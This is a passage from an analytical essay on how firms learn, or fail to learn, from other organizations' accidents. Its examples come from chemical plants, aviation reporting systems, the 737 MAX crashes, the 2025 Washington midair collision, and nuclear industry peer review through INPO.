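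To tell whether a difference from the rival matters, a manager needs to ask whether it removes a cause of the failure or only changes the surface details.

The reasoning behind this test is simple. Most accidents need several conditions at once. For the fire at the competitor's paint plant, these were solvent vapour in the tank, a cable that had stopped carrying static away, and a spark strong enough to ignite the vapour. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a fire in any one batch is roughly

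P(vapour) × P(failed cable) × P(strong spark)

With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 0.001, or one fire per 1,000 batches. A plant that makes only water-based paint has no solvent vapour, so the first term and the product are both zero. A less volatile solvent that halves the first term also halves the risk. A plant with newer tanks but the same cables has the same risk as the competitor, because the newer tanks change none of the three terms.

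| Claimed difference | What the accident required | Does the difference remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Our tanks are twenty years newer | A cable that had stopped carrying static away | No, if the new tanks use the same cables |
| We make only water-based paint | Solvent vapour | Yes |
| Our managers are more careful | Nobody noticing the loose cable | Only if someone actually inspects the cables |
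| We would have drilled the well differently | A blowout, then no effective way to stop the spill | Possibly the blowout, but not the weak response plan |

A difference between firms can remove one cause of a failure and leave others in place. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Crawley tells teachers that the accident does not readily transfer to Britain. The refinery's vents met American industry guidance but would not have been acceptable under British practice. That difference is relevant because it would remove part of the physical path to the explosion. But Crawley also names bad supervision, engineering, and training or procedures as the root causes. Stricter rules about vents would remove none of these, so a British refinery with the same weaknesses could have a different accident.

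Crawley lists the belief that "It could not happen to me!" among the usual reasons for incidents. His two pieces of advice are compatible as long as the reader applies the first only to the vents.

The test also gives a better way to choose w than a general impression of how alike two plants are. Suppose two of the competitor's three fires began with loose cables, and the third began in a type of pump that Marlow doesn't own. Marlow can count the two cable fires and leave out the third, but still count all 1,000 of the competitor's batches, because the cables were in use for every one. Its estimate becomes 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.75 fires per 1,000 batches, the same as if it had given the competitor's whole record a weight of about 0.56. An engineer who disagrees now has to dispute something specific about the pumps or cables.

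Firms find it harder to judge whether a rival's failure applies to them when people cannot agree on how to describe its cause. While the Deepwater Horizon crew was running its pressure test, the night shift was arriving and a manager was leading a group of VIPs through the crowded room. A rival could truthfully say that it never allows tours during tests. Aloisio and Marais deliberately removed such details and summarised the finding as managers giving operators too many tasks at once, a description that could apply to almost any drilling company.

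They used this method to compare 30 accidents with 33 failed or troubled projects, including Google Glass and the F-35 fighter. They found 23 causes, most of which appeared in both groups. This supports the view that failures in very different settings have common causes. But the method makes some overlap likely, because any two failures will look alike once someone removes enough detail. The sample also contains no successful projects, so it can't show how often successful organizations have the same weaknesses.

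Aloisio and Marais recognise that advice can be too general. They criticise earlier recommendations, such as putting the best people on a project, as valid but giving a manager nothing to act on, and they link their own general causes to more than 900 specific examples. A manager reading about a rival's accident can reasonably compromise by describing each cause as broadly as possible while still identifying something she can check at her own firm. "A cable came loose on a twenty-year-old tank" is too narrow, and "the company cut costs" is too broad. Marlow's manager can act on "someone cancelled a safety inspection and nobody reviewed the decision" by looking through her own cancelled inspections.

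The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a British chemical works, shows how the description of a failure can affect whether other firms think it applies to them. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side with a bypass pipe resting on scaffolding, without analysing the forces on it. The pipe tore out, and the explosion killed 28 people. Few factories use the same process, so a manager elsewhere could dismiss the accident for that reason alone. But the site had also lost its mechanical engineer to cost-cutting and had no formal procedure for reviewing changes to equipment. Many factories make temporary repairs, and some do so without a mechanical engineer or a formal review.

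Crawley asks students to imagine themselves at Flixborough when energy costs were rising and the plant's future depended on savings, and to consider whether they could have resisted the cuts. The exercise makes them see the decisions as people faced them at the time, which partly guards against hindsight.

None of this works if the causes are still unknown. In the first weeks after an accident, a firm may have only press reports and a list of its differences from the firm involved. Giving the accident moderate weight is then more defensible than giving it none, provided someone revises that weight when the investigators report. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear operators could point to a large and real difference in reactor design, and AI developers have offered lists of differences after one another's incidents. In each case, a reader needs to know which causes the differences remove before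 deciding how much weight the incident deserves.

ESReDA accepts that much learning depends on context, so it doesn't treat every dismissal as a failure to learn. It suggests asking whether people in a firm often say "that couldn't happen to us" without explaining why. Writing the explanation down also helps because the differences between firms can disappear. Suppose a plant dismisses the paint fire because it keeps no solvent on site, and its manager records that reason. Anyone who later proposes a solvent-based product may then realize that the old fire has become relevant.

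## Aviation: confidential reporting and shared data

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew had descended in stages to 7,000 feet when the controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a case study by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They then descended to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a part of the approach they had not yet reached. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

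The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly and that the crew had misunderstood the controller's terms. It also found that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same way six weeks earlier, at the same place on the same approach. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the United pilots reported the ambiguous chart through their airline's new programme for anonymous safety reports. United's other pilots and the FAA learned of the problem, but there was no accepted way to pass such a warning quickly to other airlines, so it never reached TWA's pilots.

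United had hidden nothing, and the FAA knew too, but the airlines had no channel for reporting near misses. The FAA set one up within months.

### Confidential reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976. It works in five steps.

1. Someone files a report. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can all describe an event that worried them, including their own mistakes. Of the 2,568 reports that arrived in March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 and controllers sent 83.
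2. NASA receives it. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, which gives pilots a good reason not to confess to it. The FAA therefore pays for the system, but NASA, which has no power over pilots, sets its policy and runs it.
3. The reporter gains limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has no violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.
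4. Analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter for more detail. They then return the slip bearing the reporter's name, which serves as proof of having reported in time, and remove anything that would identify a person or an airline.
5. NASA distributes the lesson. The de-identified report goes into a database that anyone can search, and NASA describes some events in a monthly bulletin. When a report reveals a present danger, NASA sends an alert to people who can correct it. Alerts in 1996 covered confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a faulty autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747.

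In its first twenty years, the system handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching a reporter's confidentiality. It issued more than 2,500 alerts, or roughly one for every 135 reports. The other reports help only if someone searches for them or notices a pattern. Even when NASA issues an alert, it cannot order anyone to act on it.

Immunity also affects who reports. A pilot who suspects a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody did. A rise in reports about an airport may therefore mean it has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots there fear punishment. NASA stated that the system had undoubtedly saved lives but gave no estimate of how many, and it would be hard to derive one from these reports.

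### Pooling what flight recorders capture

Flight recorders also capture events that pilots miss or think too minor to report, but for a long time each airline analysed only its own recorder data. Since 2007 the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined recorder data from many airlines with their pilots' reports and the government's own records. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), ASIAS members included 46 scheduled airlines, and its data covered 99% of US airline operations.

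Terrain-warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, have almost eliminated accidents like TWA 514's from American passenger flying. But voluntary reports showed that pilots were getting warnings they considered wrong or overcautious, and were starting to ignore them. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off the alarm when the plane was in no danger. The industry adopted two remedies, and reports of nuisance alerts then fell. Without pooled data, an airline with only a few such reports might have concluded that its own pilots were careless.

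Airline safety staff also meet in person twice a year at Infoshare, where they describe problems and remedies to one another in confidence. The meeting began with a handful of operators, and by 2018 more than 800 people took part.

### The joint safety team and its 73%

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) turns this information into changes that airlines agree to make. Government and industry formed it in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines had killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission had just called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

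Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's methods in the trade magazine AeroSafety World (2007). CAST first studied crashes in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents from several countries, set out the sequence of events in each, and listed everything people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the official investigators had not mentioned. They proposed 106 possible remedies and scored each for how well it would work. A second group then asked whether airlines could afford the remedies, fit them into their operations and adopt them without years of rule-making.

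Thirteen projects remained after this filtering and a similar study of accidents during approach and landing. CAST required each project to justify its cost. It also kept members' data confidential unless the owner agreed to share it.

CAST members join voluntarily, but once they agree on a project, each is expected to support it. FAA inspectors also check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may inspect it more closely if it has not. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had nothing like this in its first decade.

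By 2007 CAST estimated that it had cut the risk of fatal accidents in the United States by 73%, at a cost of $540 million over 13 years. It put the average cost of accident risk at $90 per flight before the programme and $32 once the plan was complete, a saving of more than $670 million a year.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the 73% depends on the team's judgment of its own projects. The team scored each past accident for severity, estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and adjusted for how much of the project airlines had completed. It did not count accidents before and after.

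Actual deaths did fall. The FAA reports that the fatality risk dropped by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Accident rates had also been falling since the 1950s, long before CAST existed. A team formed after an unusually bad run of accidents will also probably see improvement whatever it does. CAST reduced this problem by measuring from a ten-year baseline, 1987 to 1996, but the bad run makes up about a quarter of that period.

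A better test would be whether the kinds of accident CAST addressed became less frequent soon afterwards, while other kinds did not. In one example from Matthews, turbulence accidents appeared to decline after CAST's turbulence projects began in 2003. This is suggestive, but it covers only four or five years, and the rate had always fluctuated. CAST probably prevented some crashes, but nobody has shown how many.

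### Why varied accidents taught airlines more

CAST's analysts looked for several causes in every crash. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, give a reason to think this matters. They followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, during which the airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents. Two coders read the NTSB's account of each event and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and weather. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied the causes were:

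variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An accident with only one cause scores zero. They calculated the score within each event and across all of an airline's events over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

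Airlines whose past events had more varied causes went on to have fewer events. The average was about 4 events per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across events with 1.7 fewer.

Haunschild and Sullivan think that accidents with varied causes force an airline to look for deeper ones. An executive told them about two accidents at his airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline asked what they had in common and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep departures on time. If both accidents had involved pilots, the airline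 might have blamed the pilots and looked no further. Consistent with this, airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes later had fewer pilot errors, though it may have been the pilots who learned, not the airlines.

The benefit was greatest for specialists, airlines that fly few types of aircraft, such as Southwest, which flew only one. The biggest carriers, which fly many types, gained nothing from variety in their own accidents, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large airlines have departments that study industry data, and that regulators put more pressure on them.

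That last result is poor evidence of vicarious learning, because the industry's total miles rise over time along with everything else that makes flying safer. The finding about variety is also weak, because airlines with more events tend to have more kinds of cause. The two measures were so closely correlated (0.82 for variety across events) that a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects. The number of causes on record also depends on how thoroughly investigators looked.

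If the finding is right, a specialist airline has a reason to read about other airlines' accidents, since its own are few and may be much alike. Haunschild and Sullivan did not test this, but they mention a case in which one airline did not adopt another's remedy. British Airways recommended changes to a water deflector on Concorde in 1995, and investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made them.

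### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. A sensor on the nose had given a false reading of the angle at which the plane met the air. Software called MCAS, which relied on only one of the plane's two sensors at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response until the pilots lost control.

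Almost no airline pilot knew about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both referred pilots to an existing procedure, switching off the motor that moves the horizontal tail, without mentioning MCAS by name. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later.

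In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. A US House committee made the analysis public a year later. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, on the assumption that nearly all crews would now respond correctly.

Other airlines and their pilots responded to the crash. American Airlines' pilots' union asked Boeing executives in November why nobody had told pilots about MCAS. Southwest decided to add a cockpit display of the sensor's reading to its MAX aircraft. This was vicarious learning in the strict sense, although a display could not stop MCAS. One American captain used NASA's reporting system that month to complain that the manual was badly inadequate. But airlines kept flying the plane. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading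 set off MCAS, and 157 people died. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

Between the two crashes, much of the public discussion was about Lion Air. When Indonesian investigators published their first findings in November, Boeing's statement focused on the airline's repairs and on a flight the previous evening, when a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same plane and landed safely.

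Evidence supported this view. The final report on the Lion Air crash, released in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, several of which concerned maintenance and crews. A repair shop had set the replacement sensor wrongly, Lion Air's mechanics had not caught the error, and the previous evening's crew had left important details out of their report. Pilots' actions also mattered in the second crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the tail motor as the directive required, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and they later switched the motor back on. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance.

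None of this made the crash a local problem. A MAX crashed in this way if three things happened:

P(false reading) × P(MCAS acts on it) × P(crew fails to recover)

Better maintenance would lower the first term, but not to zero, because a bird can break a sensor in flight, as the NTSB concluded had probably happened to the Ethiopian plane. Better training would lower the third term. The second was close to 1 in certain phases of flight on every MAX, whichever airline owned it. An airline with excellent pilots could reasonably have given Lion Air's crash less weight than its own experience, but it had no grounds for almost ignoring the crash.

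Like other near misses, the safe landing the evening before was ambiguous. It showed that a crew could recover, but this crew had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, and an ordinary flight would have had only two pilots.

Putting most of the blame on other airlines would be unfair. They could not inspect or change the software, and both the manufacturer and the regulator had told them that the procedure was enough. Haunschild and Sullivan warn that once an airline attributes an accident to a pilot and replaces the pilot, it tends to assume that the problem is gone. After the Lion Air accident, other airlines could attribute it to the pilots without replacing anyone, because those pilots worked for Lion Air.

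### Warnings that reached the databases

In the MAX case, Boeing and the FAA had the most important information and gave airlines only part of it. The next major failure happened at an airport where pilots, controllers and radar had been recording the danger for years. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines, that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

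In testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) describes what the various systems already contained about helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

| Source | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines, pooled in ASIAS | 85 close calls from February 2020 to October 2024 | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports |
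| Cockpit collision-avoidance alerts, picked up on the ground | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
| An FAA system for detecting risky traffic | About 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height | FAA reviewers checked mainly for broken rules |
| FAA radar records | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA had not used them for this purpose |

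The FAA's detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout that period. PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see the radar data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports.

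Helicopter operators mostly did not know that they had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. A collision-avoidance system warns the crew of the aircraft that carries it, but the pilot of the other aircraft may never find out if that aircraft has no such system. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its involvement. The NTSB attributes the operators' lack of awareness to the FAA having no process for notifying those involved, but confidentiality probably makes such a process harder to build, because an analyst who has removed an operator's name from a report can no longer warn that operator.

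Some of these numbers look more alarming in hindsight than they were. Aircraft pass close to one another at any busy airport, usually with the pilots in sight of each other, and without a standard measure of "too close" nobody could easily tell whether Washington was worse than other cities. But no database was needed to see that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the river's eastern shore, would pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33.

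After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA did neither. The controllers also asked it to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for traffic on the ground. Of the six steps from a failure to a lasting change, the first four took place, but the fifth, changing practice, did not.

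The FAA removed that stretch of the route six weeks after the collision, and in December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. In a February letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked for a public database of close encounters, based on an objective definition, and a process for notifying everyone involved in a near miss while the data still exist. Such notification would have helped TWA in 1974 only if "everyone involved" had included other airlines flying the same approach.

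Other evidence from 2026 on these systems is mixed. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Severe incursions rose by 44% in 2025, while the total fell slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). Severe cases are rare, so part of the rise may be chance. The transport department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors miss root causes when they do not consistently analyse past data for repeated violations, the aviation news service AIN reported in January (AIN, 2026).

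To encourage voluntary reporting, the FAA issued an order in October protecting certain safety information that industry groups share with it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). More reports will help with dangers that nobody has yet described, but they would have made little difference at Reagan National, where the FAA already had reports it had not acted on. In November, a National Academies review found that hazardous gaps that contributed to the collision still existed there (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that one unresolved problem is a conflict over the altitude requirements for routes.

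## Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. That level was rising even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. They had been trained not to overfill the system, so they shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They took about twenty minutes to find and isolate the open valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its fuel survived.

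On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators there cut back the same pumps for the same reason. This reactor was at 97% of full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident wrecked a billion-dollar reactor. Carroll (2004) explains in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* that one control-room indicator made the fault harder to see because it showed the position of the valve's control switch, not the position of the valve itself.

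### Warnings that stopped before they reached operators

Babcock & Wilcox had made the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and within weeks some of its engineers understood what had happened at Davis-Besse. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, traced the warnings that these engineers and others wrote.

| Date | Author | Warning | Where it stopped |
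|---|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, Babcock & Wilcox | Customers need instructions not to shut off the pumps too early | Of seven colleagues, one replied, defending the operators |
| January 1978 | A reviewer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Operators could be misled by the pressurizer level | The NRC did not notify utilities |
| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, Babcock & Wilcox | The same danger, with a proposed instruction | The customer-service side held it back over a technical objection |
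| 1977–78 | Carlyle Michelson, Tennessee Valley Authority | An analysis of why the level misleads | It went to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but not to other utilities |
| August 1978 | Donald Hallman, Babcock & Wilcox | A request to settle the objection to Dunn's instruction | The company had not settled it by March 1979 |

Dunn wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, fuel damage would have been possible and perhaps probable. Some engineers had a fair objection to his instruction. They worried that operators who left the pumps running might fill the whole system with water, and about what that would do to the valves and pipes. But there was no deadline for resolving the question, and the customers who could have pressed for an answer did not know about it.

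In late 1979 the NRC investigated whether Babcock & Wilcox had broken its legal duty to report defects, in a case titled *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*. Fear of lawsuits or lost sales may have played some part, but the memos read more like ordinary office delay.

Utilities might not have acted on a warning. In *Learning From Organizational Experience*, Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002) write that early nuclear plants shared older power stations' attitude of running equipment until it broke. Their staff paid little attention to minor problems at other plants unless they affected production. Three Mile Island had also had repeated trouble with the same equipment itself. The utility's president, Herman Dieckamp, told the Kemeny commission that inadequate feedback of experience had contributed significantly to the plant's vulnerability.

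### How INPO works

In response, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to find incidents like the one at Davis-Besse and make sure that every operator heard about them. Carroll notes that the industry also hoped to prevent further regulation.

INPO collects reports of events from every US plant and screens them for ones that could happen elsewhere. It then sends all its members an account of the causes and recommendations for action. Plants must respond to the most serious of the reports INPO sends, and the next inspection team checks what they did. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that software now tags each incoming event so that analysts can follow trends. INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", meaning precursors to more serious ones, between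 2020 and 2030, and Place said that the industry had beaten its target every year.

About every two years, an INPO team spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching people work. When it finds a shortcoming, it documents the causes and works with the plant on a remedy. INPO has 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan from the industry, so some inspectors run similar plants and take what they have seen back to them.

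The team's findings go to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). One executive told Rees, the political scientist who wrote the main study of INPO, that INPO's president would put up the ratings with the utilities' names, starting with the best, and that the room was very uncomfortable by the time he reached the worst. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

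Utilities face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer jointly owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when setting premiums. The NRC can shut a plant down. It also relies directly on INPO in one area, accrediting training programmes, and checks each year that INPO's process meets the intent of the federal training rule.

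NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the utilities took the unusual step of giving INPO, which they oversee, ample authority to press any one of them to change. Responsible Care, by contrast, for years let chemical companies assess themselves.

### Hostages of each other

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that utilities agreed to inspection by other operators because Three Mile Island convinced them that the worst-run plant in the country could force all the others to close, since the public did not distinguish between good and bad operators. The NRC similarly refers to the industry's recognition that the action of any one utility affects them all.

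Later events support the argument. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany promptly closed eight reactors, although their condition had not changed since the month before. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was out of service, including those of companies whose plants had come through the earthquake safely.

Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company whose warning cut the chance of such an accident at another company by one in 10,000 would therefore save up to $16,000 in expected payments for each reactor it owned, not counting any damage to its reputation that it avoided.

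Another advantage for the utilities was that most held regional monopolies in 1979, so an accident in Pennsylvania brought no customers to a utility in Georgia. Airlines and paint makers can win customers after a rival's accident, which limits how well INPO's procedures would work in other industries.

### Peach Bottom

Shared fate gives the other utilities a reason to press a bad operator, but the operator may not listen. At Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's pressure failed for more than two years. The case is unusually well documented because Austin (1988), writing for Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had described the whole history to the utility's board.

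In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and put the plant in the lowest category, 5. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reaction. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain in person, partly because the plant had not trained its operators on similar events at other plants. INPO could therefore see that the company had received a lesson from elsewhere but had not passed it on to its operators. That November INPO raised the rating to 4.

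On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators then heard allegations that essentially all the control-room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Some had played video games, and others had fought with rubber bands.

Head office then blamed the problem on bad operators at one plant, which looks like distancing through differencing inside a single company. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that outside consultants had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultants' president told Pate that the root causes were at head office, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. By October the plant was back in category 5. When an INPO team presented its latest findings that month, the chief executive asked why it was telling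 him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

Pate took the matter to the board in a January 1988 letter, and within months both the chairman and the president had left the company. Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power, which also owned shares of Peach Bottom, sued Philadelphia Electric. Chief Judge Gerry described the litigation as fuelled by the shutdown.

Peach Bottom suggests that INPO depended on federal authority, although Claims Journal credits its success to chief executives and private peer review instead. INPO spotted the trouble early and correctly identified its source, but little changed until the NRC closed the plant and the company started losing money. The NRC's own private warnings in 1986 had been no more effective, though, and its inspectors had not stopped the sleeping either. Rees concluded that INPO owed its power to the NRC. That seems about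 right, but the NRC also needed somebody to tell the company's board what was wrong with its management, and INPO did.

### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its ratings and plant reports confidential, on the theory that operators will be candid with colleagues only if reporters and lawyers cannot find out what they say. People who lived near Peach Bottom therefore could not have known in January 1986 that the industry's inspectors had given the plant their worst rating. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

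INPO's reports name the plants but are closed to the public, unlike the pilot reports that NASA publishes with identifying details removed. The names make the reports more useful to other operators, who can call the plant and ask questions. But because the public can't read them, residents, investors and legislators depend on what the regulator finds for itself, and outside researchers can't test whether INPO's ratings predict anything.

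The regulator and the industry's own body are close in other ways too. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts to other countries for the safety of its reactors, names INPO as a co-preparer. Readers who trust both organizations may find that efficient, but anyone who distrusts either has few independent documents to consult.

### What plants do with other plants' events

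INPO's reports solve the problem of 1978, when nobody sent the warning, but they do not ensure that a plant uses a warning well. John Carroll of MIT and his colleagues, who spent years studying how nuclear plants review incidents, found that a written account seldom contains enough information to act on. Carroll compares an entry in an industry database to an advertisement. Almost every entry names someone to contact, and a reader who wants to adopt the remedy has to telephone, visit the plant or invite its staff over.

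Carroll counts a plant's withdrawal from "nonessential" industry activities, such as meetings, among the earliest signs of trouble. He gives the example of Millstone, in Connecticut, which pulled back in the 1980s when the cost of building a third reactor strained its finances. By 1996 all three reactors were shut down amid safety problems.

Plant staff also have to divide their attention between outside reports and their own. Carroll estimated in 2004 that a typical plant identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. Teams investigated the few most serious ones. The researchers found repeated conflict between investigators, who wanted to study the causes in depth, and their managers, who wanted recommendations they could carry out quickly. Managers often waited for a draft instead of joining the work, then weakened or rejected its proposals.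 One chemical company avoided this conflict by having its teams explain what had happened without recommending anything, so that managers had to work out the remedy themselves.

Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011), in *The gift of failure*, call the gap between analysis and implementation considerable and poorly understood. They argue that learning requires a change in behaviour, and that new behaviour won't last without new understanding. Most of this research covers a small number of plants reviewing their own incidents, and lessons from another company are presumably even harder to put into practice.

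The most embarrassing case occurred at Davis-Besse itself. Early in 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles on top of a reactor vessel, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel, leaving a thin stainless-steel liner to hold in the reactor's pressure. Other plants had reported corrosion from boric acid since the 1980s, and INPO had been circulating reports to every plant, including Davis-Besse, for more than twenty years. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience.

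### Did plants become safer, and was it INPO?

American plants produced an average of about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% in most years since the early 2000s, mainly because they break down less.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) modelled the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage, before and after Three Mile Island. These outages matter for safety because each one tests the systems that shut a reactor down and cool it. The risk of an outage fell after the accident, which fits the idea that the whole industry learned from one plant's failure.

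INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in those years, because every utility joined at about the same time and left no group of American plants outside it to compare. The NRC ordered new equipment, better control rooms and more operator training. Utilities bought simulators, and young plants had fewer faults as they aged. Outages are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a manager can avoid one by keeping a reactor running when it may be unsafe.

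Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a better comparison to study a different question, whether reactors became less safe after they were sold. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. A likely reason is that an owner who sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever the reactor stops.

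This method compares sold plants with unsold ones, so it cannot detect an effect that INPO had equally on both. If INPO prevented one outage a year at every plant, both groups would improve by one and the difference between their improvements would be zero. The result is still relevant to the shared-fate argument, because the new owners competed with one another and one might have expected them to care less about the industry's reputation. They were not noticeably more careless with their own plants, but the study did not measure whether they became less willing to help others.

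*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby, NEI, credits INPO alongside the utilities' own culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's shift to concentrating on the largest risks. Nobody has been able to quantify INPO's contribution, so the case for it, though plausible, depends mostly on its methods and on histories such as Rees's.

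### Chernobyl: a difference that mattered

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Western operators said their reactors were different, and they were largely right. In the Soviet design, losing cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. In the water-cooled reactors common in the West, the water also sustains the reaction, so losing it slows the reaction. The Soviet control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the power as the rods went in, and the building around the reactor was much weaker than a Western containment. These differences are relevant because they remove causes of the explosion. In 1989, after a long review, the NRC concluded that its regulations needed no immediate change.

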